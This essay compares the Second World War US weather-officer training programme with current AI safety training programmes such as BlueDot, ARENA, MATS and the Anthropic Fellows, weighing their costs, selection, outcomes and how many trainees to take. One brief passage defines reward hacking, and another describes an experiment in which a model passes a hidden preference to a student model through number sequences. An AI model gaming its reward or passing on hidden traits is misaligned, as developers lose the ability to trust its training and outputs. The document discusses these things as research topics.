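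The shortage makes sense because forecasters and researchers do different work. A forecaster has a few hours to turn the latest observations into a prediction, so he needs speed, judgement and methods that usually work. A researcher tries to find out where those methods fail and why, which takes more mathematics, years of study, and an employer willing to pay for work that may not improve any forecast soon. The A course took only 33 weeks because it concentrated on forecasting and gave little time to dynamic meteorology, on which most theoretical research depended.

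Judging by doctorates, few of the trainees could have moved into research. Universities awarded 56 doctorates in meteorology from 1947 to 1950 and about 50 from 1953 to 1957. If 1951 and 1952 were similar, the total was about 130 in eleven years. Even if wartime weather officers had earned all of them, that would be about 2 per cent of the 6,200. The wartime programme had filled weather offices, where many people worked shifts that left little time for research.

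The programme may even have held research back for a few years. Cushman notes that the Scandinavians at UCLA had little time for research while they were teaching the armed forces, and Rossby made much the same complaint in 1943. The country's leading theorists spent much of the war teaching beginners, which was reasonable in wartime but a loss to the science.

The committee thought that more small grants or a few regional centres would not be enough. The working group on research, which Charney led with Thomas Malone, proposed a national institute organised by a group of universities and funded by the National Science Foundation. Byers's group on education proposed that the universities form a joint committee to review research needs. After the report came out, Byers telephoned Henry Houghton at MIT and urged him to take the lead. Houghton had agreed to the class of 1,750 cadets in 1942,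 and he, Byers and Rossby already knew from the UMC how a committee of universities could work with the government.

The result was the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR). UCAR's *Preliminary plans for NCAR* gave the National Science Foundation enough detail to decide whether to support the institute, but left much of the scientific programme and budget for its future staff to settle. The Foundation signed a contract in 1960, and NCAR opened in Boulder, Colorado. Fleming's *Atmospheric Science* (2014) treats 1957 as the point when the field turned from dependence on charismatic leaders to reliance on committees, corporate organisation and government sponsorship.

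In December 2025 a White House official said that the administration wanted to eliminate NCAR's climate work and move some of the center's functions elsewhere. By February 2026 the National Science Foundation was considering how to narrow the center's work and whether to hand its supercomputer, research aircraft and main laboratory to other operators.

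## How do AI safety training programmes recruit, teach and place people today?

AI safety, like meteorology in 1940, is a young field that relies on short courses to bring in people from other subjects. Its researchers and policy specialists try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Others write evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something dangerous, or work on control, which covers safeguards that should hold even if a model works against the people using it. Others specialise in computer security, law or government policy.

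People from these programmes go on to work for AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profit research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports that in 2025 people from its training programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK institute.

Four programmes show the range of training available: a large online course, an engineering bootcamp (ARENA), a mentored research programme (MATS) and a fellowship inside an AI company. All four were still running in the second half of 2026. A newcomer may take several in turn, and ARENA lists MATS fellows among its former participants.

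### Thirty hours online

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. That total includes biosecurity students, so the number who studied AI safety is smaller. BlueDot has raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

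BlueDot Impact's technical course takes about 30 hours, less time than a wartime cadet spent in class in a week. Students can finish it in six days at five hours a day or in six weeks at five hours a week. *Technical AI Safety* describes each unit as two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call in which about eight students discuss the material with a facilitator.

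BlueDot Impact's 30-hour course is too short to train a researcher, so it is probably most useful for finding people. Staff look for promising students during the course and introduce them to hiring managers and heads of fellowships. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into AI safety.

BlueDot has claimed that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. Thomas-Walters notes that BlueDot did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it had counted or explain its method. If the claim applied to all 10,000 students, 2,500 people would have landed such roles. The figure more likely describes a smaller group, or includes jobs that students already had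 or that are outside AI safety.

### Five weeks of programming

ARENA runs an in-person course in London that teaches the programming needed for experimental safety research. Its eighth round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and it scheduled a ninth for October and November. ARENA received 571 applications for the eighth round, up from about 370 for the seventh. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted 5 or 6 per cent of applicants. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished.

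The organisers advertised in a few places where people already knew something about AI safety, such as the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They wanted people likely to use the skills for safety, because the same skills are useful for building more powerful AI. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview. Twelve of the 26 who finished the programme had doctorates or were studying for them, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA says that it is not a true entry-level programme.

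The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants build a small network of the kind behind today's language models and learn methods for finding out how it works. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations. Participants spend the last week on a project of their own and on looking for work.

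On a typical day, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Four assistants took turns teaching the eighth round. Each evening the participants fill in a two-minute form, and a program uses their answers to pair people who work well together.

On average, participants rated their skill in reinforcement learning at 3.0 out of 10 before the course and 6.0 after it. For evaluations, the average rose from 3.7 to 7.3. They thought the material from the four taught weeks would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn on their own. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations, which they had spent one week on in the course. One participant thought the course had helped mainly by providing structure and motivation.

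These ratings are weak evidence of skill, because ARENA tested applicants' programming at entry but relied on participants' own ratings at the end. People who enjoyed a course may overrate their progress. Their answers to specific questions, such as whether they could build a particular kind of machine-learning program, are more believable than their general ratings, and rose even more.

Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs at the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had started because the candidate was at ARENA. ARENA asked on the last day, too early for most of any effect on careers to have appeared.

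### Three months with a mentor

MATS pairs people with working researchers for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. In 2026 it added a third annual cohort, in the autumn, and new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. Its next cohort starts on 19 January 2027. MATS will pay those fellows $6,400 a month, cover their housing, meals and travel, and give them a computing budget.

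MATS has increased its number of mentors faster than its number of trainees. In the winter of 2023-24, it had 63 trainees and 20 mentors, or about three trainees for each mentor. In 2026, it had about 120 trainees and 100 mentors in a cohort.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application records, is the best account of how MATS selects its fellows. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35 per cent, and skills such as communication 15 per cent. About 600 applicants then chose research groups to apply to, and the mentors in each group ranked their candidates. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

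Over three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted whether MATS would admit them but not how highly their mentors would rate them. Programming ability may still matter, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test, and a test can separate strong applicants from weak ones without ranking the strong ones correctly. Everything in the application together explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

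Other evidence suggests that the choice among good applicants is partly luck. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reviewed his early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. He had rated one of the two who went on to do best as somewhat above average and the other as below average. Some of the people MATS rejects are therefore probably as promising as some of those it admits.

After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 80 per cent of recent applicants got one.

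In December 2026 MATS reported that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. A year earlier, Kidd, who helps to run MATS, had put the share at 80 per cent for alumni from before 2025. The newer figure includes more people who had finished recently, some of whom may still have been studying or looking for work, so the fall does not necessarily mean jobs had become harder to find.

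What counts as work in the field also matters. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. One described his job as "alignment and pretraining", so he could reasonably be counted under either safety or capabilities.

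### Four months inside an AI company

The Anthropic Fellows Program started as a pilot in which Anthropic planned to support 10 to 15 people for six months. More than 200 people had taken part by the autumn of 2026, and fellowships now last four months. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper.

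In one project, fellows gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it also began to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same original model. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered. This result is useful to any company that trains one model on another's output.

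Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program do not need a doctorate, published papers or experience with machine learning. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office. Two of the five tracks the notice lists for the January 2027 cohort, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine-learning systems, teach skills at least as useful for building AI as for making it safe.

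Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full time on safety. In the first cohort, over 80 per cent produced papers and over 40 per cent joined, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a summary of an earlier announcement. So later cohorts must have had lower rates, though some recent fellows may not have had time to publish.

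The hiring figure partly reflects Anthropic's own recruitment, because the company chooses the fellows, watches them work for four months and then decides whom to employ. It might have hired some of them anyway after an ordinary interview, but the fellowship probably lets it take a chance on people with unusual backgrounds.

Training is also expensive, at about $127,000 for each fellow over four months, not counting benefits, office space or the mentors' time. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives the stipend as $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 in total. Computing costs of about $15,000 a month add $60,000.

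### The four programmes compared

The table gives the latest figure for each measure, with its date. A dash means that the programme's announcements do not give one.

| | BlueDot Impact | ARENA | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | – | 571 (spring 2026) | about 2,200 (summer 2026 cohort) | – |
| Share offered a place | – | 5 to 6% (spring 2026) | about 5.5% (summer 2026 cohort) | – |
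| Entry standard | by application (2026) | coding test and interview (spring 2026) | reasoning test, further assessments in some tracks, mentors' ranking (autumn 2026) | strong Python; no doctorate or experience in machine learning required (September 2026) |
| Length | 30 hours (2026) | 4 to 5 weeks (2026) | 10 to 12 weeks (2026-27) | 4 months (2026) |
| Trainees per teacher or mentor | about 8 (2026) | about 6.5, if all four assistants were present (June 2026) | about 1.2 (2026) | – |
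| Cost per trainee | less than $7,100 (2026) | travel and housing, no stipend; total – | $40,800 for each additional fellow (late 2025) | about $127,000 in stipend and computing (undated notice) |
| Working in the field afterwards | 25% in "impactful roles" (2026 audit) | 6 of 26, all with offers before the course (June 2026) | 75% of pre-2026 alumni (December 2026) | over 35% joined Anthropic (autumn 2026) |

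BlueDot's cost per person is an upper limit, calculated by dividing all the money it has raised by the number of people it has trained. The true cost is probably much lower, because the money also pays for grants and future courses. The MATS figure is probably too low for 2027. MATS now advertises a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, which total $43,200 before housing and meals, although fellows may not spend the whole budget.

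The last row mixes different outcomes at different times, so it cannot show which programme works best. MATS counted alumni up to several years after they finished, ARENA asked people on their last day, and Anthropic's percentage leaves out fellows who went to work on safety elsewhere.

### How large is the field?

The field also has policy programmes and several more technical ones. Thomas-Walters reports an estimate by Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's staff shortages, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. The number of individuals is probably somewhat smaller, because some take more than one programme in a year. More growth is likely, since Kairos, another organisation that supports training, raised $50 million in 2026.

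The number of people already working in AI safety is less certain, partly because it depends on the definition of AI safety work. An engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft might count, and so might a civil servant who spends one day a week on AI policy.

Alumni records give a minimum for the number of people working in the field. MATS had 446 alumni in late 2025, so if 75 per cent of them were working in the field, there were about 330. At least 70 Anthropic fellows joined the company, although some may also be MATS alumni. Between 330 and 400 people working in the field had therefore come through these two programmes. The total must be considerably larger, because it also includes the programmes' mentors, graduates of other programmes, and everyone who entered through a doctorate or an ordinary job application.

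Training has grown quickly. A MATS cohort was almost twice as large in 2026 as in the winter of 2023-24, and MATS ran more cohorts per year. Applications to ARENA rose by about half between two rounds in the same year. But these figures measure places and interest, not the number of new jobs. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can judge grants. If she is right, the field needs newly trained junior researchers least.

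### Would they have entered the field anyway?

Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one published its full cost per successful outcome. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its participants.

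MATS publishes more about itself than most programmes do. In its alumni survey, which had a 46 per cent response rate, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably". Thomas-Walters focuses more on the 30 per cent of alumni who said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway, in which case part of MATS's success comes from selecting them.

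A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of all alumni at the time. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the admissions figures, treats the results as an upper limit because successful alumni are more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. If these answers are right, much of the benefit to fellows is that MATS helps employers notice them. This helps the field only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or nobody.

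The number of people a programme adds to the field per graduate is the share of its graduates working there minus the share who would have worked there anyway. Dividing the cost of a place by that difference gives the cost of each added person. The table below shows the size of this uncertainty, using MATS's figures of 75 per cent and $40,800 a place. The values in the first column are assumed, since nobody has measured them.

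| Graduates who would have entered anyway | People added per 100 graduates | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | about $63,000 |
| 30% | 45 | about $91,000 |
| 50% | 25 | about $163,000 |
| 70% | 5 | about $816,000 |

All four rows are consistent with what MATS has published, although the cost in the last is thirteen times that in the first. The calculation leaves out any benefit from getting people into the field sooner or making them better at their work. It also assumes that each graduate's job would otherwise have stayed empty, but if an equally good candidate was available, the programme added nobody by filling it.

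AI Safety Camp, a small programme that has run since 2018, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of its participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. Even this estimate depended partly on surveys, and the assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject.

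Thomas-Walters proposes a stronger test. Most programmes score their applicants and set a cutoff, and the people just above it differ little from those just below. A programme could check how many in each group were working full time on AI safety eighteen months later, mostly from public information such as LinkedIn. A sharp difference at the cutoff would be the programme's effect.

One programme could not measure the effect precisely. Suppose 45 of 60 people just above the line were working in the field, and 30 of 60 just below it. The difference would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. This would show that the programme had some effect, but not whether it was large or small. Five programmes that pooled groups of this size could reduce the margin to between 7 and 8 points. The method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants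 could more easily have found jobs without help, though they might also gain more from a good mentor.

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field as quickly as possible, even if some of them would have entered it anyway. He added that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's results in detail but had not published its findings. He also objected to a reader's suggestion of choosing fellows by lottery, because he expects AI to advance so fast that accepting a slightly weaker cohort could do serious harm.

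Speed is a reasonable goal, but a comparison with rejected applicants could also measure speed by recording how long each group took to find a first job in the field. The objection to a lottery does not apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions that programmes have already made. MATS has application records for five cohorts, so with its past applicants' consent it could start the comparison without changing its admissions.

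## What does the wartime record suggest for AI safety training?

AI safety programmes could learn how much they add to the field by comparing the applicants they accept with those they narrowly reject. They would still not know how many people to train, because that depends on how many jobs there will be a year or more later. The AAF faced the same problem in 1942 and planned for more than twice as many weather officers as it needed. Much of its experience applies to AI safety, but the Army had methods that were ready to teach, the power to give its graduates jobs and a quick way to test their work.

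### Estimating the need

No organisation is responsible for estimating how many AI safety researchers the world will need. The nearest substitute is a report by John Teichman of MATS Research, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders late in 2025. He asked what kinds of people they needed and why hiring was hard, but he did not count positions. MATS had published a similar report in 2024. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked, though the types of role it had described still seemed right.

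The AAF could count its own posts and still got its estimates wrong, even for small groups. According to Walters, the Weather Wing calculated in October 1943 that the AAF would need 504 radiosonde operators by January but have only 437. In December the AAF planned to train ten more every eight weeks throughout 1944. About six weeks later, after a new calculation of troop numbers, it announced a surplus and ordered the training to stop in February. Just over a month after that, the Weather Wing expected a shortage overseas and began setting up another course. AAF headquarters objected that, by the wing's own figures, there were 48 too many operators in the United States.

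An estimate for about 500 people in a single organisation went from shortage to surplus and back in roughly six months. An estimate of AI safety jobs in 2028 will probably be less reliable, because it would have to cover companies, charities and governments that make their own decisions. AI safety programmes that run several short cohorts a year do have the advantage that they can change their intake every few months, whereas the AAF's C course recruited students 20 months before they could become weather officers.

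### How long before a trainee is useful?

A MATS fellowship takes at most 12 weeks, compared with 33 for the A course, but few people can lead research after 12 weeks. A new weather officer could do his job when he graduated, at least at a station with experienced colleagues. Commenting on a report by the research group Arb, Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and it often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors.

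A fellow who joins MATS in January 2027 and gets a 12-month extension will finish around April 2028. They will probably need several more months before they can work without close supervision, so two years from entry to independent work is a reasonable assumption. Like the C students, AI safety trainees run the risk that the need will shrink before they are ready to meet it.

MATS reduces the risk by choosing people who are already close to useful. Kidd wrote that many of the applicants it rejects are already very proficient researchers or engineers. The AAF preferred men who already knew calculus for the same reason. A programme that cannot predict the need two years ahead can make a better guess about the next six months, so it takes less risk with experienced applicants, who can be ready sooner.

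### Finding enough teachers

The wartime universities could expand quickly because each instructor taught about 20 cadets, so keeping one graduate in 20 was enough to double the staff. The staff's proportional growth after each class equals the number of trainees per teacher multiplied by the share of graduates who stay to teach. MATS has about 1.2 fellows per mentor, so five of every six fellows would have to become mentors to double the number of mentors in one round.

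They would also not be ready to mentor research. A new weather officer could teach cadets to draw the maps he had been drawing a month earlier, but a research mentor has to judge whether a question is worth asking. The wartime method would work better for a programming course such as ARENA, which has about six and a half participants per teaching assistant and could double its teaching staff by keeping about 15 per cent of its participants.

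MATS Research identifies the shortage of senior people as a major limit on the growth of technical AI safety organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become senior. But a few larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people and could not hire more because of internal headcount limits, so adding mentors would not help everywhere.

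### An agreed body of knowledge

By 1940 the Bergen methods were ready to teach, so when the AAF needed thousands of forecasters, it did not first have to work out what they should know.

AI safety researchers still disagree about which methods will work, especially on systems much more capable than today's. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by a researcher, lists several problems that the field has not fully solved, including reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the hard part comes earlier, in turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question that someone can study and in deciding which questions matter.

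Training passes on what the teachers know, so it is most useful when they know the right things. If AI safety programmes trained 2,000 people in one popular research method and the method failed, the field would have 2,000 specialists in a failed method, many with a reason to defend it. Something similar happened on a small scale during the war, when the AAF sent officers to the tropics with methods developed for Norway.

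Programmes can still teach what most researchers accept, such as how to train a small model, run a fair experiment and read the results. Those skills resemble the mathematics and physics of the wartime B course, which would have been useful whichever theory of storms was right. The methods should stay open to revision. When the Training Command wrote down the A course in 1944, Byers said he hoped this did not mean "freezing" the curriculum, because meteorology was still a young science. AI safety is a younger field, and the models it studies keep changing.

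### Practice on real work

AI safety programmes are better at giving trainees practical experience than the wartime universities were. A cadet at New York University spent 18 hours in the model weather station, while a MATS or Anthropic fellow works on a research project for most of the programme.

The gap in AI safety training is work that only an employer can offer. MATS Research reports that AI companies separate safety research from building safeguards into products. The engineers who build these safeguards must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. They need experience with large, shared codebases, and companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. In policy, candidates who understand the technology often do not know how agencies and legislatures make decisions.

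The hiring managers' remedies resemble the model weather stations. One is to give trainees access to a large shared codebase, where they would propose changes for colleagues to review. Another is to place policy trainees in congressional offices or government agencies. The wartime experience suggests setting these up before expanding training, since the model stations opened too late to help the largest class much.

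### A test of competence

A forecaster predicts tomorrow's pressure, cloud and rain, and by the next evening anyone can check how accurate he was. This let the AAF compare cadets with working forecasters in 1944, and would have let a station commander spot a weak graduate within weeks.

Most AI safety research can't be scored the way a weather forecast can. A safeguard may look sound until a more capable model bypasses it, and a good paper on an unimportant question may look much like a good paper on an important one. Some skills are easier to test. A programme could plant a flaw in a model and ask trainees to find it, or give them a published result to reproduce. ARENA already tests programming at entry and could give the same kind of test at the end. Such tests would check the equivalent of plotting a weather map correctly, but they would not show who can choose a good research question.

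Employers therefore rely on people they trust. In the MATS interviews, the most persuasive evidence about a candidate was that the interviewee or a respected colleague had worked with them. Before 1940 the Air Corps similarly preferred applicants recommended by an officer who had already taken the course. This is a reasonable way to choose a few people, but it favours those who already know someone in the field and is hard to use for thousands.

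Some hiring managers said three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A standard written assessment by each fellow's mentor, covering judgement, speed, communication and independence, would be cheaper than either. It would also let a programme check later whether the ratings had predicted anything.

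### An employer bound to take graduates

The Army could keep students from the draft until a class had room for them, and it could make a graduate a navigator if it had no weather post for him. An AI safety programme can pay its fellows, but it cannot oblige anyone to employ them. The Anthropic fellowship comes closest because the trainer is also a possible employer, but it does not promise a job.

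The difference has some advantages for AI safety. The AAF ran the large classes of October 1943 after it knew it had enough officers, partly because it had promised the B students commissions. An AI safety programme that discovers a surplus can shrink at once. Its graduates are also free to work elsewhere, and many employers value programming skills. Some would probably go to companies that use those skills to make AI more powerful, which would suit the graduates but could work against the programme's purpose.

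Programmes could copy part of the Army's arrangement by asking employers, before each intake, to commit to a number of posts. Government institutes with multi-year budgets are probably best placed to do this. Even a commitment covering a third of a cohort would make the estimate of jobs more reliable.

### A profession to absorb them later

The number of postwar jobs limited how many weather officers stayed in meteorology, and the growth of research depended on government money.

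AI safety work could be steadier, because companies and governments will need people to test AI systems for as long as they use them. But fewer of its jobs are as secure as those in a national weather service, and those at non-profits often depend on grants. Walters records that the AAF kept some established courses running on a "token" basis late in the war, so that the curriculum, equipment and experienced instructors would be available if needed again. Funders could do the same with AI safety courses when demand for trainees falls, which would be cheaper than closing and rebuilding them.

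### How fast should training grow?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field would achieve more by growing rapidly, even if the average quality of its researchers fell. He thinks high standards for research grants and for later programmes such as ARENA and MATS could prevent much of the damage. If that failed, funders could slow growth by cutting grants. He also doubts that quality would fall, since most clever people do not yet work on AI safety.

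The wartime record supports part of this, since the high-school graduates on the C course were nearly as able as the college men on the B course. But when a later stage is strict, mistakes hurt the people who have already joined. The AAF was also slow to cut back once it knew it had too many trainees. Kidd's last resort would work only if funders used it early.

The MATS interviews suggest a different priority, although Kidd helps to run MATS and advised on the report. If organisations cannot supervise more juniors, training more of them will mostly produce more rejected applicants. The remedy is to find or develop more supervisors, including research managers, who need not be outstanding researchers. Supervision probably matters most for research fellowships and least for short online courses, which need few mentors.

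In the same essay, Kidd mainly argues that the field should value founders more, because new organisations create jobs and places for other people. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that more people should start organisations but denied that a lack of founders was limiting the field's growth. The commenter also pointed out that the best-known founders connected with AI safety started Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most powerful AI systems. Founding more organisations might therefore speed up AI development as well as make AI safer.

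Africa would favour senior researchers over both newcomers and organisations. He expects AI to make the technical work of research much cheaper, which would raise the value of people who can choose a good direction. He concludes that the field should stop funding people whose main job is to carry out other people's ideas.

The history of meteorology partly supports putting senior people first. The expansion of 1940 was possible only because Rossby and a few others were already running departments. But the field had needed twelve years of slow growth to prepare for that expansion, which lasted four years. If AI safety has only a few years, it will have to rely mainly on the senior people it already has and those it can attract from other fields.

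### What if AI systems do the research?

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how far its own researchers rely on AI. In the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research.

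In October, AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

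These dates matter for anyone planning an intake, as the timetable shows. The last row assumes the two-year delay.

| Date | What is expected |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new fellow starts training |
| September 2027 | End of the 18 months in which Africa thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judgement about research questions |
| Late 2027 to late 2030 | Employers in the MATS interviews expect to need fewer juniors for technical work |
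| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| January 2029 | The fellow can work independently |

If agents kept improving at the same pace, they would complete more than 90 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks by the end of 2027. Progress may not be linear, and the tasks that remain are probably the hardest. Even so, a fellow who spends 2027 learning to run other people's experiments may finish when little of that work is left.

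If a planner thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will be doing a trainee's intended work by January 2029, the expected cost of training each person who ends up doing that work doubles. The chance would be much lower if trainees could start work within six months, so the possibility of automation favours short training for experienced people over long training for beginners.

AI agents also change what trainees should learn. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to pause or release a system, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do because they notice when the AI has written bad code. Programmes could therefore have trainees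 check AI-written research from the first week. Like wartime forecasters who had to fly through the weather they had predicted, trainees would learn to compare a confident answer with what actually happens.

There are also reasons to keep training people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that today's models are not yet trustworthy enough to take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes four levels of automation proposed by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. The article places existing tools, including Anthropic's agents for auditing its models, at the lowest level, where people write the procedure and AI does some of the tasks.

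*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that unfinished human research can be useful after AI takes over research, because people can direct AI researchers to continue it. Without such work, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This is a good argument for people who can develop a new line of research within a year or two, which few beginners can do.

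If employers stop hiring junior researchers, they will also stop producing senior ones. That would do a great deal of harm unless AI soon replaced senior researchers too. Nobody can know yet whether it will, so a small, steady intake of beginners is worth keeping as insurance.

### Planning an intake for 2027

Suppose a programme has 50 mentors who can each supervise two fellows at a time, and it runs one cohort in January 2027 and another in July, so it can take up to 200 fellows that year. One graduate in ten stays on as an assistant and becomes a mentor after two years. The others all look for jobs in AI safety, and the organisers guess that 45, 90 or 180 jobs will be available to them. These numbers are invented, but a real programme could fill in its own.

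| Fellows taken in 2027 | Graduates looking for jobs | If there are 45 jobs | If there are 90 jobs | If there are 180 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | everyone placed | 45 jobs unfilled | 135 jobs unfilled |
| 100 | 90 | 45 people without jobs | everyone placed | 90 jobs unfilled |
| 200 | 180 | 135 people without jobs | 90 people without jobs | everyone placed |

If the three guesses are equally likely, an intake of 50 leaves an average of 60 jobs unfilled. An intake of 100 leaves an average of 30 jobs unfilled and 15 graduates without jobs, and an intake of 200 leaves an average of 75 graduates without jobs. Under the planning rule for weather officers, 100 is the best of the three if an unfilled job is between half as bad and twice as bad as a graduate without a job.

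Suppose the organisers expect AI to take over much junior work, and put the chance of only 45 jobs at one half and the chance of each of the other two guesses at one quarter. An intake of 100 is then best if an unfilled job is between one and three times as bad as a graduate without a job. If the two are equally bad, an intake of 50 is just as good.

The organisers can do better by waiting to set the size of the July cohort. They could take 50 fellows in January, which is safe on all three guesses, and ask employers in June how many people they expect to hire. Depending on the answers, they would cancel the July cohort, take another 50 fellows or fill all 100 places. If the answers were accurate, every fellow would have a job, and on average only 15 jobs would be unfilled. The answers will not be perfect, but this plan is much less likely to repeat the mistake of the October 1943 classes.

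The number of mentors also limits later growth. An intake of 100 would produce ten new mentors by 2029 and raise the programme's capacity from 200 places a year to 240. An intake of 200 would raise it to 280. Those 40 extra places would be a poor reason to train 100 more people in 2027, especially if AI systems are doing much of the research by 2029.

### How much can one wartime case prove?

Nobody in AI safety seems to have drawn on the wartime weather programme, though some have looked at similar histories. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published short case studies of how other fields, including bioethics and geriatrics, had grown. Kidd, in an essay on founders, draws on business instead and cites Y Combinator, which invests in and advises start-ups.

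The programme proves little about whether fast training builds a field, because the postwar growth of meteorology had several other causes. It is also a single success, run by an army in wartime, while AI safety is a civilian field with different problems. People are more likely to remember and study programmes that worked.

The narrower lessons depend less on this one case. Simple arithmetic shows that a longer course requires forecasting demand further ahead, and that a field whose teachers each take one or two trainees cannot grow as fast as one whose teachers each take 20. The AAF also misjudged its needs for weather officers, observers and radiosonde operators separately. The same organisation made all three mistakes, so they were not independent, but they are harder to blame on one careless planner than a single mistake would be.

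The Signal Corps weather school of the First World War was less successful. Its graduates found few jobs and almost nowhere to continue their studies.
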